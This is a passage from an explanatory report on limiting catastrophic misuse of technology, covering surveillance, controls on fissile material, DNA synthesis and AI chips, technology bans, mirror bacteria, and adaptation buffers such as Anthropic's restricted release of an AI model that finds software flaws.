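Bostrom also doubts that persuasion would help much. He estimates that halving the apocalyptic residual might reduce the risk from easy mass destruction by only 5% or 10%. In the formula, halving p halves the risk because attempts are assumed to be rare. Bostrom instead assumes that nobody knows how many willing people a new weapon would require. It might take a thousand, one per city, or only one. If the required number could lie anywhere across six powers of ten, with each power equally likely, halving the residual changes the outcome in only about 5% of cases, because a factor of two is about 0.3 of one power of ten. Across three powers of ten, it changes the outcome in about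 10%. In the remaining cases, either there are still enough willing people or there were already too few.

Detection depends heavily on how many people are in a plot, because any of them might boast, quarrel, make a mistake or lose their nerve. If each member of a ten-person plot has a 5% chance of giving it away, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. For a person working alone it is 5%. So when a technology becomes easy enough for one person to use, both N and q rise.

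Kallenborn and Ackerman recommend that intelligence or police agencies assign a person or unit specifically to look for groups with existential aims. That person or unit would watch terrorist groups that declare such aims, factions within other groups that hold them, and nonviolent apocalyptic organizations. Watching peaceful believers conflicts with freedom of religion and speech, and Japan's police faced the same difficulty with Aum.

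### What the evidence shows about stopping attacks

Most attempts to calculate the odds concern nuclear terrorism. In *Atomic Obsession* (2010), the political scientist John Mueller lists 20 steps that a group would have to complete to obtain a bomb and set it off. If the group had an even chance of completing each step, its overall chance would be (1/2)²⁰, or about one in a million. If it had a one-in-three chance at each step, the overall chance would be about one in 3.5 billion.

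The weakness of this calculation is that it treats the 20 steps as independent. A group that has obtained bomb material and smuggled it across a border has shown that it has money, discipline and good contacts, so it is more likely than most to manage the next step. If the chance of success at each step, given success so far, were 80%, the overall chance would be about 1%. At 90%, it would be 12%. The list shows that the task is long, but the overall chance depends almost entirely on the chance at each step, which nobody has measured.

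Matthew Bunn, who studies nuclear security at Harvard, also multiplied probabilities in *A Mathematical Model of the Risk of Nuclear Terrorism* (2006). His model includes how many groups are trying, how often they try, how they might obtain nuclear material and how likely they are to succeed. One plausible set of values gave a 29% chance of a nuclear terrorist attack within ten years. The absence of an attack in the two decades since is weak evidence against this figure, because if the risk had stayed constant, the chance of 20 years without one would have been 0.71², or about one half. Bunn stressed how uncertain the estimate was. He and Mueller were both estimating the chance of a single explosion, which would be terrible but not an existential catastrophe.

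*Building on Clues* (2010), by Kevin Strom and colleagues, examined 86 terrorist plots against American targets between 1999 and 2009. In more than 80% of the foiled plots, the first clue came from something a police officer or member of the public had noticed. This is encouraging for efforts to stop plots that involve strangers, purchases and travel, but less so for stopping a scientist whose preparations look like ordinary work.

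These studies are not enough to estimate q. Some of the foiled plots would have failed anyway, and nobody knows how many plotters gave up without being noticed. The plots also involved ordinary weapons. A government that stops nine out of ten bombings might stop a larger share of attempts to end the world because it would try harder, or a smaller share because the attempts would look unfamiliar.

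Few studies have rigorously tested whether counterterrorism works. A 2006 review by Cynthia Lum, Leslie Kennedy and Alison Sherley found more than 20,000 publications on terrorism, but only seven studies that tested a countermeasure with even moderate rigor. Metal detectors in airports had reduced hijackings, though there were signs that terrorists had turned to other kinds of attack. Some measures, including military retaliation, appeared to do no good or to increase terrorism for a time. It can therefore be unclear how far even a busy, well-funded agency has lowered p or q.

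### How good would it have to be?

Suppose that capable actors worldwide make one attempt every ten years in total, and that every attempt that isn't stopped ends in catastrophe. If people will tolerate a risk of catastrophe of at most one in ten thousand a year, the authorities have to stop 99.9% of attempts. If attempts are ten times as frequent, the authorities have to stop 99.99%. If there is still one attempt every ten years but only one in ten unstopped attempts would end in catastrophe, stopping 99% is enough.

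Three layers of protection that each stop 90% of attempts would together stop 99.9% if they fail independently. They may not, since an attacker who knows how to avoid one layer may well know how to avoid the others.

Nobody could learn from experience whether such a system is reliable enough. To be 95% confident that it stops at least 99.9% of attempts, one would need to see it stop about 3,000 in a row, which would take 30,000 years at one attempt every ten years.

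Screening people in advance has a different problem, which is that when dangerous people are very rare, almost everyone flagged will be harmless. Suppose that one person in the earlier round figure of 180,000 able people is dangerous, and that a test classifies both dangerous and harmless people correctly 99% of the time. It will probably catch the dangerous person, but it will also flag 1% of everyone else, or about 1,800 innocent people. Someone who fails the test therefore has only about a 1 in 1,800 chance of being dangerous.

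The consequences depend on how the people who fail are treated. An agency could quietly take a second look at 1,800 people. A second test, equally accurate and fully independent, would leave about 18 innocent people on the list, with a 98% chance that the right person is still on it. Locking up all 1,800 or ending their careers would be a grave injustice, and it might give some of them a motive they didn't have before.

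The numbers get much worse when everyone can use the technology. Bostrom finds it plausible that more than one person in a million belongs to an "apocalyptic residual" that nothing can deter. At one in a million, that is 8,000 of the world's eight billion people. The same test would wrongly flag about 80 million people and miss about 80 of the 8,000.

### Preventive policing and global governance

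Bostrom argues that if anyone could cause mass destruction, states could stop nearly every attempt only by watching their citizens closely enough to intercept anyone who began to prepare an attack. He illustrates this with a "High-tech Panopticon", in which everyone wears a tag around the neck fitted with cameras and microphones. Software examines the recordings as they come in and passes anything suspicious to an official, who can question the wearer or send the police. He calculates that this would cost about $140 per person per year, or less than 1% of the world's income.

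He thinks the public would accept extreme measures after a few cities had been destroyed, perhaps even the jailing of a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Using the 99% test would put far more innocent people in jail than that. If there were one plotter among 180,000 people, a test would have to clear about 99.94% of the innocent to keep the number wrongly jailed to a hundred.

Policing within each country would not be enough. If a single person anywhere could start a pandemic that killed billions, one state that refused to monitor its citizens, even to protect their privacy, would put all the others at risk. Domestic surveillance also would not stop governments from attacking each other, and it might make war worse, since the bloodiest wars have depended on states that were good at taxing and conscripting their people. Bostrom therefore argues that some vulnerabilities also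 call for a global authority able to impose a solution on every state. He warns that such a system could take many years to build, while a dangerous discovery might leave only days or hours to respond. States could build the system in advance and leave most of it switched off, but he concedes that this would make oppression more likely.

Bostrom writes that only real-time worldwide surveillance would give civilization a general ability to deal with easy mass destruction. He presents this as one reason for stronger policing and global governance, to be weighed against others, and its strength depends on how likely the vulnerable world hypothesis is to be true. He explicitly offers no judgment on the overall balance, though readers often take his argument as a recommendation. He says he left out most of the case against these measures because it is already well known.

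The most serious objection is that a world government with these powers could increase existential risk. Governments have carried out many of the deadliest mass killings in history, often against their own people. A world government would have to suppress dissent to keep control, and it would have reason to block any change that threatened its position. No rival state could resist it or take in its refugees. It might also want dangerous technologies for itself. Bostrom's version uses AI to watch everyone and might keep nuclear weapons in case a country tried to break away.

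A government with the power to prevent a catastrophe may also choose not to. Many governments could easily end wasteful farm subsidies or tax pollution properly, but they don't, because the small groups that benefit lobby hard. A world government could serve narrow interests in the same way, and voters would have even less influence over it.

Defenders of Bostrom's analysis reply that the objection often applies to a milder problem than the one he posed. If vaccines or protective equipment would contain the danger, the technology is not a black ball, which by definition devastates civilization unless something like this system is in place. They add that stronger surveillance need not be total or permanent, since it could cover a few dangerous activities during an unusually risky period and then end. But governments seldom give up such powers willingly, and nobody has designed a world authority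 that would reliably give them up.

The disagreement is partly about whether worldwide surveillance would reduce the risk from misuse by more than it would increase the risk of permanent tyranny, which Ord counts as an existential catastrophe. Suppose, with invented numbers, that surveillance would cut the yearly risk from misuse from 0.5% to 0.1%. If it also added a 0.5% yearly risk of tyranny, the total would rise to about 0.6%. If it added only 0.05%, the total would fall to about 0.15%. Nobody has a good estimate of either risk.

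### Surveillance that protects liberty

In *Notes on the Vulnerable World Hypothesis*, Nielsen (2023) calls Bostrom's solution extreme and suspects that there are others. He still asks whether anyone could design a surveillance system that detects and stops catastrophic acts while leaving people at least as free as they are now. He calls this "provably beneficial surveillance". He means a system with very strong guarantees, using proofs for the parts that allow them and strong practical safeguards for the rest. He thinks it is impossible to prove mathematically that any real-world system is good.

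He argues partly that existing surveillance has done less harm than he would have predicted in 2000. Apple knows far more about him than the Stasi, the East German secret police, knew about most of the citizens it watched, yet serious abuse seems rare to him. He doesn't consider Apple or the American intelligence agencies models, but he wants to know why they haven't done worse. He also observes that governments and companies have usually built surveillance systems with little outside oversight or competition, and have rarely divided the work among bodies with different motives. He finds this encouraging because it means designers have hardly tried the obvious improvements. Bostrom similarly suggests a system that works only with permission from several independent parties and shows each official only what the task requires.

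Nielsen leaves the system's design to later work. It would have to meet two conflicting standards, since a system that misses almost no attackers will tend to flag many innocent people, and each added safeguard gives someone a chance to delay or block a response. His comparison with Apple may also depend more on circumstances than on design, because Apple answers to courts, journalists and customers who can buy another phone, and a single worldwide system might not.

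## Controls on materials, equipment and access

As well as using surveillance and screening to identify dangerous people, governments can control the things those people would need. If nobody can make a technology without a particular material, machine or service, officials can check the relatively few people who ask for it instead of trying to work out who among millions is dangerous. A scarce input like this is called a chokepoint. Controlling it limits N, the number of able actors, because people with the skill and the will to use the technology still can't get what they need.

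To control a technology, a government first looks for an input that is needed for every way of making it. The government then requires sellers to check who each buyer is and what the buyer wants the input for. It also has to look for people who lie to sellers, steal the input or buy it elsewhere.

A chokepoint lasts longest if the input is scarce, only a few suppliers make it, its use is hard to hide, and it has no substitute. The three best-known candidates differ greatly on these points.

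| | Fissile material | Synthetic DNA | Advanced AI chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scarcity | Very scarce | Cheap, and laboratories use it every day | Expensive, but the same computing power costs less each year |
| Suppliers | A few governments and companies | Many companies in many countries, plus machines that make DNA inside a laboratory | A handful of companies |
| Visibility | Production plants are hard to hide | Use looks like ordinary research | Large data centers are hard to hide, but a few chips are not |
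| Substitutes | None for a nuclear explosive | Biologists can alter existing DNA | Better methods need fewer chips, and some finished models are free to download |

### Fissile material

Under the Non-Proliferation Treaty, states without nuclear weapons agree not to acquire them and to let the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) inspect their civilian nuclear sites. Inspectors visit the sites, check operating records and install seals and cameras. Some governments also give the IAEA intelligence from satellites and spies.

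Most of the effort to stop nuclear weapons from spreading goes into monitoring plutonium and enriched uranium. Allison and Herzog (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation*, explain that producing either material releases detectable emissions or requires a large plant, whereas a government can assemble the weapon in a small laboratory.

Under the original system, inspectors mainly checked the sites a government had declared. Iraq was therefore able to build a large secret program at undeclared sites with equipment from abroad, and inspectors largely missed it until 1991. The IAEA then drew up an Additional Protocol, which gives inspectors wider access in countries that accept it. Later evasions included A. Q. Khan's network, which sold nuclear technology illicitly; Iran's undeclared enrichment and heavy-water facilities, which came to light in 2002; and a secret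 Syrian reactor, which Israel destroyed in 2007. Detection has usually improved after failures like these.

Detection also does not stop a violation unless someone acts on it. In the early 1990s, inspectors found discrepancies in North Korea's nuclear declarations, but the country still tested a bomb in 2006.

Still, far fewer states have nuclear weapons than Kennedy feared. Safeguards don't fully explain this, but they may have changed how interested states behaved. The political scientist Vipin Narang distinguishes states that hide a weapons program, states that sprint openly for a bomb, and states that hedge by building up civilian technology that would shorten the path to a bomb while putting off the decision to make one. Good detection makes hiding riskier and hedging more attractive. Allison and Herzog count roughly ten technologically advanced treaty members that know the whole process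 for producing bomb material but have not built weapons. These states could still become nuclear powers, though the controls have kept them from doing so.

### A model of hiding and finding

Allison and Herzog also built a model of how new technology might change the chance of catching a secret program. They give a score, P, to technologies that help a state build a bomb unnoticed, such as 3D printing and AI, and another, D, to technologies for detecting it. The gap between them is the "Relative Advantage Index":

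RAI = P − D.

P starts at 20 and D at 50, so the detectors begin 30 points ahead. P then follows an S-shaped curve toward a ceiling of 120, which stands for physical limits that even very good AI cannot remove:

P(t) = 120 ÷ (1 + 5e^(−gt)),

where t is in years and g sets the speed of growth. D goes up in steps, by 5 points in year 3 and 4 points in year 7. The gap determines the chance that anyone detects an attempt:

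chance of detection = 0.1 + 0.9 ÷ (1 + e^(0.4 × RAI)).

The chance of detection never falls below 0.1, because a defector or a stray trace of uranium might expose even a very well-hidden program. The expected number of undetected attempts, R, is each year's rate of attempts multiplied by the chance of missing one, summed over ten years. The basic rate is 0.05 attempts a year worldwide, or one every twenty years.

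The model has three speeds of growth for the technologies that help a proliferator. Their initial doubling time is about three years in "Limited AI", about two years in "Disruptive AI" and seven months in "Transformative AI". Each speed has a version in which governments invest heavily in a detection "moonshot", which raises D by 12 points in year 1 and by 10 points in each of years 3 and 6, and makes detection respond more sharply to the gap. In other versions, states become bolder as hiding gets easier, and the rate of attempts rises to as much as four times its starting value. For each version, the model calculates the expected number of undetected attempts in ten years.

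| | Usual upgrades | Moonshot | Usual upgrades, bolder states | Moonshot, bolder states |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Limited AI | 0.17 | 0.003 | 0.17 | 0.003 |
| Disruptive AI | 0.26 | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.13 |
| Transformative AI | 0.40 | 0.39 | 1.44 | 0.90 |

The chance of at least one undetected attempt is 1 − e^(−R), which is 16% when R is 0.17 and 76% when R is 1.44.

The moonshot removes nearly all of the risk when growth is slowest. It removes almost none when growth is fastest and the rate of attempts is constant, because P passes 100 by year 3 and D never exceeds 82. The result of 0.40 is also close to the maximum, because 0.05 attempts a year amounts to only 0.5 attempts in a decade, and detectors always catch at least a tenth of them.

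Allison and Herzog offer the model as a way to organize the problem rather than a forecast, and its numbers are largely assumptions. The scores have no units. They get the rate of 0.05 by assuming that each of ten capable states has a 0.5% chance per year of starting a secret program. As a check, they count the secret programs discovered since 1991, leaving out two that began earlier, and get a rate of about 0.06. But this count misses any programs that stayed secret. The seven-month doubling time comes from measurements of AI capabilities, and nobody has shown that the ability to hide an enrichment plant grows at a similar speed.

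Two figures in the paper do not match its equations. The paper cites an IAEA goal of detecting about 90% of significant diversions of material, but under its formula, fewer than one attempt in 100,000 goes undetected when the lead is 30 points. Detection falls to 90% only when the lead has shrunk to about five points. The paper also claims that raising the detection floor from 10% to 15% would halve the risk in the fastest scenarios, but by its equations the risk would fall by about 6%.

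The model's more durable lesson is that inspectors can lose a large lead before anyone responds if hiding improves smoothly and detection improves only after a scandal. Allison and Herzog found that when the curve is steep, making an upgrade two years earlier helps more than doubling its size.

### Synthetic DNA

A biologist who needs a gene can send its sequence to a company and receive the DNA by post. Many companies compare each order with databases of dangerous pathogens and toxins and check whether the customer has a legitimate reason to want the DNA. They then fill, delay or refuse the order.

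Companies began screening orders for synthetic nucleic acids voluntarily. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026) traces the practice to the synthesis of poliovirus in 2002, after which private groups took the first steps against misuse and, in the mid-2000s, developed screening software. But a voluntary system puts careful companies at a disadvantage, because they pay for screening and their competitors don't have to. An open letter of June 2026 called for mandatory screening. Its signatories included life scientists, security experts and former White House officials, according to GEN's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026). The heads of several leading AI companies also signed.

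The United States issued a policy on DNA synthesis on November 5, 2026, which takes full effect in October 2027. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes its main rules. Anyone who receives federal money for life science research may buy synthetic DNA, and the benchtop machines that make it, only from certified suppliers. Those suppliers must screen orders with software tested by NIST, a federal standards agency. They must verify customers, report suspicious orders and keep records for at least eight years. New benchtop machines must not run any job that approved screening software has not authorized, except for limited offline use under tested conditions. A researcher who breaks the rules can lose funding immediately and remain ineligible for up to five years.

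The policy does not cover privately funded laboratories, companies or individuals. Suppliers that also serve customers the policy covers may choose to screen everyone, but a supplier with only private customers has little reason to. Two bills in Congress would extend screening to the whole American market. 王 (2026), in *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*, reports that Gigi Gronvall of Johns Hopkins University pointed out further gaps. The policy covers only new benchtop machines and encourages, but does not require, manufacturers to take back old ones, and biologists have many ways to modify DNA without ordering it from scratch. Drew Endy of Stanford University doubted whether NIST would get enough money to do so much work so quickly.

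British rules are weaker. The government published guidance for companies in 2024, and ministers were considering a screening law in August 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Britain plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons*. The European Commission included mandatory screening in the Biotech Act it proposed in December 2025, but the act isn't binding until the European Parliament and the member states adopt it.

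A national law also covers only part of the market. China has about 34% of the world's DNA synthesis providers, according to ChinaTalk's *How the US and China Can Cooperate on AI Biorisk*, which recommends putting screening on the agenda for US-China talks. *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point* (Hopkins, 2026) suggests that American rules could spread without a treaty if foreign companies had to screen orders to sell to American customers.

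Reporting suspicious orders matters as much as refusing them. By 2030, the biosecurity funder Sentinel Bio wants more than 80% of providers to screen both orders and customers, and 90% to recognize dangerous sequences in realistic tests (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026, *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain*). Suppose, as a simplification, that 80% of companies screen and each of those catches 90% of dangerous orders. A buyer who picks a company at random would then be caught 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9). If companies don't report their refusals, a buyer who tries three companies has a 63% chance that at least one fills the order. If a single suspicious order is enough to start an investigation, the buyer has only about a 2% chance of placing all three orders without starting one.

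This calculation assumes the buyer does not know which companies fail to screen, since a buyer who knew could avoid screening by ordering from one of them. Sentinel Bio's targets therefore include keeping buyers unsure which companies these are, and keeping DNA cheap and easy to get for honest customers.

### Advanced computing

Training the most capable AI models takes an enormous number of specialized chips. *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation* (Kembery, 2024) explains that these chips are attractive to regulators because large clusters are easy to detect, officials can count the chips and deny them to particular buyers, and very few companies produce them. A single Dutch firm, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced ones. Since October 2022 the United States has used the small number of suppliers to restrict exports of advanced chips to China, though it has changed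 the rules several times.

These controls work much better against large projects than small ones. Toner thinks they can realistically reduce the number of actors able to build a cluster of hundreds of thousands of chips, but considers them useless for stopping someone from putting eight chips in a basement. If smugglers divert 1% of a million chips, they get 10,000, which is too few for a world-class cluster but enough to put eight chips in each of 1,250 basements. Export controls on chips also don't stop anyone from using a model whose weights are already free to download, and a customer may be able to rent computing power in another country without importing anything.

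Regulators can also apply extra rules to any model trained with more than a threshold amount of computation, as the European Union does in its AI Act. A fixed threshold gradually stops covering the capability that worried them. Kembery cites an estimate that the computation needed for a given level of language-model performance halves every 8.4 months, with a plausible range of 5.3 to 13 months. At that rate, regulators would have to lower the threshold about 140-fold over five years to keep covering the same capability (about 25-fold to 2,600-fold across the plausible range). Each cut would extend the rules to more companies, universities and hobbyists, nearly all of them harmless.

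### When the required input shrinks

Toner's imaginary bomb needs less and less uranium as technology improves, which makes inspection harder because more sites have enough to build one. Suppose, for illustration, that ten sites in the world have enough uranium and that inspectors can make 1,000 visits a year. They can visit each site about twice a week. If the number of sites with enough uranium triples each time the required amount halves, there are about 590,000 sites after ten halvings. With the same budget, inspectors can visit each site only once every 590 years. Visiting every site once a year would take about 590 times as many visits, most of them to people with no interest in bombs.

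The agency may therefore search far more people and still watch each site much less closely than before. It can't solve this by ignoring small sites, because a small site is now enough to cause harm.

In AI this happens to older capabilities but not to the most advanced ones. Chip controls could therefore support an agreement between governments about the most advanced models long after they had stopped keeping older capabilities away from terrorists. DNA synthesis falls between uranium and AI. Central suppliers still fill many orders, but each benchtop machine adds another place where synthesis has to be controlled, which is why the American policy builds the screening into the machine.

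### Bans that lasted and bans that failed

Sandberg's *Differential Technology Development* compares the results of government attempts to suppress many technologies. Bans tend to work when the technology needs large, expensive and visible infrastructure or its use is obvious, when few people want it, and when one authority makes and enforces the decision. They tend to fail when many parties are involved, when people have strong reasons to want the technology, and when they can develop it cheaply in places that are hard to monitor.

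American export controls on encryption in the 1990s failed almost entirely. Encryption is software, so it crossed borders easily, and businesses and private citizens had good reasons to use it as the internet grew. Canada banned margarine for most of the period from 1886 to 1949, largely because dairy farmers lobbied for it, and then abandoned the ban. Drug production and use remain widespread after decades of prohibition.

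A 2006 American law on internet gambling did better by barring banks and credit card companies from processing payments to gambling sites. The law didn't outlaw online gambling, and people could still get around it, but it prevented a large market aimed at Americans from growing. Banks made a good chokepoint because there are fewer of them than gamblers and they have a lot to lose by breaking the law.

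Some of the most successful bans came before the technology was in use. A 1995 protocol prohibits weapons designed to blind people, and few armies have shown much interest in them since. A 1977 convention prohibits the hostile use of weather modification, and most countries banned human reproductive cloning after the birth of Dolly the sheep. Sandberg attributes the success of the cloning bans to very low demand. The weather convention may also have had little effect, since military weather modification has never worked reliably. These cases suggest that bans can hold for technologies that hardly anyone wants, but they are weak evidence that a ban could hold against governments or companies that expect a large advantage.

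Bans also affect honest people more than criminals. Drug laws greatly reduced scientific research on the banned drugs, while smugglers and illegal chemists kept innovating. Researchers need funding, jobs and publications, so even a modest rule can stop them. A ban on a dangerous technology could therefore delay its creation if only well-funded laboratories can create it. The same ban could later hold back the people working on defenses.

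None of the bans Sandberg examined was fully effective. A ban on margarine or gambling still achieves most of what its supporters want when some people evade it, but if one user of a technology can cause a catastrophe, a single violation may be enough. Sandberg expects that if cheap and deadly technologies are possible, someone will eventually develop them even if the law forbids it.

### Mirror life and restraint before the threshold

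The effort to prevent mirror life is the clearest current attempt to stop a technology before anyone creates it. Many of the molecules in living things come in left-handed and right-handed forms, and life on Earth uses only one form of each of its main building blocks. A mirror bacterium would use the opposite forms throughout. The synthetic biologist Katarzyna Adamala once worked toward making a mirror cell, but in December 2024 she and 37 colleagues, including two Nobel laureates, warned in the journal *Science* that nobody should make a mirror bacterium.

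They feared that the immune systems of people, animals and plants would fail to recognize such a bacterium, and that the viruses and predators that keep ordinary bacteria in check could not attack it. If it escaped and could survive outdoors, it might spread through many ecosystems, with no way to remove it. They did not trust built-in safety features to prevent this. A first success would also be hard to reverse because bacteria reproduce. Anyone who obtained a sample would have the finished organism without repeating the years of work behind it, so N could rise quickly from a single laboratory.

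Adamala and her colleagues recommended that laboratories not pursue mirror bacteria, and that funders not pay for the work, unless compelling evidence emerges that the organisms would be safe. In 2025 UNESCO's International Bioethics Committee also recommended a precautionary global moratorium.

Restraint has a good chance for now, by Sandberg's tests. Making a mirror bacterium would take a lot of money and several scientific advances, and according to the 2024 warning, it was at least a decade away. Few laboratories could attempt it, and no industry depends on mirror bacteria. These advantages will weaken as biologists learn to build ordinary cells from scratch, because much of that knowledge would also apply to mirror cells.

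The main disagreement is about how much related research to restrict. Individual mirror molecules cannot reproduce, and they may make good medicines because the body breaks them down slowly. Adamala and her colleagues want research on them to continue. A mirror ribosome is a harder case because it would let scientists make mirror proteins efficiently but would also be a major step toward a mirror cell. Ting Zhu, a biochemist at Westlake University in China whose group has worked toward a mirror ribosome, objects to broad limits on mirror-image biology. He argues that a living mirror organism is still very far off and that research on the molecules could bring benefits.

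As of late 2026, no laboratory has announced a mirror bacterium, and preventing one still depends largely on scientists and funders choosing not to pursue it. A ban on making mirror ribosomes would be easier to enforce than a ban on making the finished cell, because there would be more time to notice a laboratory that ignored it. But it would also prevent the development of some of the medicines Zhu hopes to make.

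## Defences, and the time available to build them

Some attempts will get past the police, the screening companies and the export controls. Defences lower s, the chance that such an attempt ends in existential catastrophe, by limiting the damage. Masks can slow the spread of an engineered disease, for example, and a hospital with its own generator can keep treating patients after hackers shut down the power grid. These measures work even if nobody identified the attacker beforehand, and most also help against accidents and natural disasters.

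A moderate improvement in defence can greatly change the outcome. Suppose that each person with a new disease infects five others on average. One case then leads to nearly ten million cases in the tenth round of infection. If masks and cleaner air cut transmission by 70%, each person infects 1.5 others, and the tenth round has about 58 cases. If they cut it by 85%, each person infects fewer than one other, and the outbreak dies out.

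### Avoid, defend, remedy

*Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) divides the path from a new AI system to serious damage into five steps. A developer creates a capability, the capability spreads, someone uses it dangerously, that use causes initial harm, and the initial harm leads to wider damage. Most work on the risks of advanced AI tries to change the first two steps. The paper uses "adaptation" to mean reducing the damage from a capability that has already spread. People can do this at each of the last three steps, through avoidance, which makes dangerous use harder or more costly; defence, which makes initial harm less likely or smaller; and remedy, which limits the wider damage.

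One possible case is a terrorist group using advanced AI to attack critical infrastructure, such as an electricity grid. Hackers working for states have already cut the power in Ukrainian cities without using AI. Small groups might be more willing than states to attempt such attacks, because they have less to fear from retaliation.

| | Measures against the attack | Factor they mainly lower |
|---|---|---|
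| Avoid | Countries cooperate to track and prosecute cyberterrorists, and operators watch for intruders | p |
| Defend | Operators use AI to find and repair flaws in their software, and warn each other about attacks | q |
| Remedy | Hospitals keep backup power, engineers practise restarting the grid, and governments compensate victims | s |

Whether a measure is a defence or a remedy depends on which event one treats as the initial harm. If it is the first infection in a pandemic, masks for everyone else are a remedy and lower s, but if it is the pandemic itself, they are a defence.

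Bernardi and his co-authors offer these measures as examples and don't claim that any particular one would work. They also warn that knowing about a danger isn't enough. Societies took decades to act against smoking after its harms were widely understood. Adapting to AI would mean repeatedly assessing new risks, choosing responses, and checking whether they work. That takes time, and AI may create new problems faster than institutions can deal with them.

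### The adaptation buffer

Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when people know what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and when that ability becomes widely available. During this time, defenders can prepare for a specific danger. A buffer always ends, because a fixed level of capability keeps getting cheaper to reproduce.

She describes two ways to lengthen the buffer. Developers can delay its end, for instance by keeping their newest models private for a while. Researchers can also make it start sooner by forecasting dangerous capabilities earlier, which is one reason she approves of trials that measure how much AI models help people with biological tasks. Suppose a capability appears in January 2028 and anyone can download it by January 2029, so the buffer lasts a year. A reliable forecast six months before the capability appears and a six-month delay in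 its spread would double the buffer to two years.

Governments could use that time to help electricity and water companies rework their security, to stockpile protective equipment and to monitor diseases better. Software companies could build the newest AI abilities into defensive products before attackers get them. Toner says she isn't an expert in cybersecurity or biosecurity and offers these only as rough examples of the kind of effort she means.

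She doesn't promise that the strategy will succeed. She is pessimistic about how the world would cope if AI advanced so fast that several new threats arrived within a few years, during an economic or political crisis. Even a single threat could leave almost no time to build defences, for example if someone discovered a technique that suddenly made models already in circulation much better at hacking. She also limits the argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of adapting to dangerous tools, but none of adapting to machines more capable than themselves.

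### Nonproliferation or resilience

Toner was replying to a paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, who want to prevent malicious actors from ever getting AI they could use to cause a catastrophe. The three propose tracking where advanced chips go, guarding the weights of dangerous models against theft, and building safeguards into models so that they won't help with attacks. Toner accepts that each measure could have a place in a broader strategy, but objects to relying on them for more than a couple of years.

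The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan are more skeptical of nonproliferation. In an essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call it "brittle" because it depends on a single chokepoint. One discovery that made models much cheaper to train could defeat it, and the damage would be greater if everyone had relied on it instead of preparing. Like Toner, they expect nonproliferation to become increasingly intrusive, because governments might have to license new models, restrict open-weight ones and limit who could use the rest over the internet.

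Some researchers prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand and recover from harm. Their best historical evidence comes from software security. Automated tools that anyone could download have long found software flaws on a scale no unaided person could match. Defenders gained more from these tools than attackers did, partly because they had deeper access to their own systems. Even so, in the early years of internet attacks, 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping and search sites.

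This history is less reassuring about existential risk, because companies survived those attacks and could learn from them. In biology, Kapoor and Narayanan count better screening of DNA orders and tighter tracking of dangerous materials as resilience. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang would presumably not object to either. Their disagreement is narrower than the labels suggest, and is mostly about whether governments should also restrict AI models.

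Resilience also depends on what governments can be trusted to do. It needs action from legislatures, agencies, hospitals, schools and small businesses, and Kapoor and Narayanan admit that the US government has done little so far. They think this is why restricting a few AI companies looks attractive. But if governments are too disorganized to build resilience, a short delay in the spread of dangerous models will achieve little, and removing the restrictions will make matters worse.

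### Is the buffer long enough?

A buffer protects people only if they can build defences before it ends. Kapoor and Narayanan estimate that the best AI models are at most a few months ahead of publicly available ones, which is at the short end of Toner's range.

A few months is enough time to repair a single software flaw. Open-source programs, which anyone can inspect and reuse, often depend on small teams of maintainers, who take about two weeks on average to patch a serious flaw, according to Techzine's *Anthropic's Mythos finds 10,000 critical software flaws*. At that rate, a team repairing 100 such flaws one after another would need almost four years. Users must then install each patch, and Jim Reavis, the head of the Cloud Security Alliance, warned that a new patch gives attackers a complete blueprint for exploiting the flaw in systems that still lack it (TechTarget's *First month of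 Mythos Preview testing exposes 10K flaws*).

Biological techniques have usually spread more slowly than AI capabilities. In *Delay, Detect, Defend* (2022), the biologist Kevin Esvelt reports that other laboratories typically reproduce a leading laboratory's advance after one year. Undergraduates can do so after about five years, and high school students after 12 or 13. These delays don't apply when trained people lack only a piece of information, which they could use as soon as someone published it.

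Esvelt thinks a vaccine would take months to make and distribute, if scientists could develop one at all. Some vaccine programs aim to develop a new vaccine and get it approved within 100 days. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Esvelt said that the omicron variant of the COVID-19 virus infected half of Europe and a quarter of the United States in the 100 days after scientists first sequenced it. A virus released deliberately could spread faster, so even a vaccine that met the target would arrive after much of the harm. Governments usually can't prepare a vaccine during the buffer because nobody knows which virus to prepare for, but they can buy masks and improve ventilation in advance.

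### Two restricted releases in 2026

On April 7, 2026, Anthropic announced Project Glasswing, which gave about 50 organizations, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, JPMorgan Chase and the Linux Foundation, early access to its model Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic did not release the model publicly because it was so good at finding unknown flaws in widely used software. The partners could search their own systems for such flaws before attackers had anything comparable.

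After about a month, Anthropic reported that more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity had been found. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, over ten times as many as an earlier Anthropic model had helped it find in version 148. Anthropic also scanned more than 1,000 open-source projects itself. Outside security firms checked 1,752 of the findings and judged about 91% to be genuine.

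Repairs came much more slowly. By late May, maintainers had patched only 75 of the 530 serious open-source flaws that Anthropic had disclosed, and some had asked it to slow the pace of its reports. Anthropic warned that a period of rapid discovery and slow patching "presents new risks". TechTarget reported that the company was already planning to release the model more widely "in the coming weeks". In June it extended the project to more partners (Davison, 2026, *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach*).

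The later numbers look worse. In *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, Patrick Garrity (2026) compared Anthropic's claims with its public list of disclosed flaws. By early September, Anthropic claimed 26,153 findings, of which 2,736 were on the list and 202 had been fixed. Two months later, Garrity could find only 217 fixes (Poireault, 2026, in *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes*).

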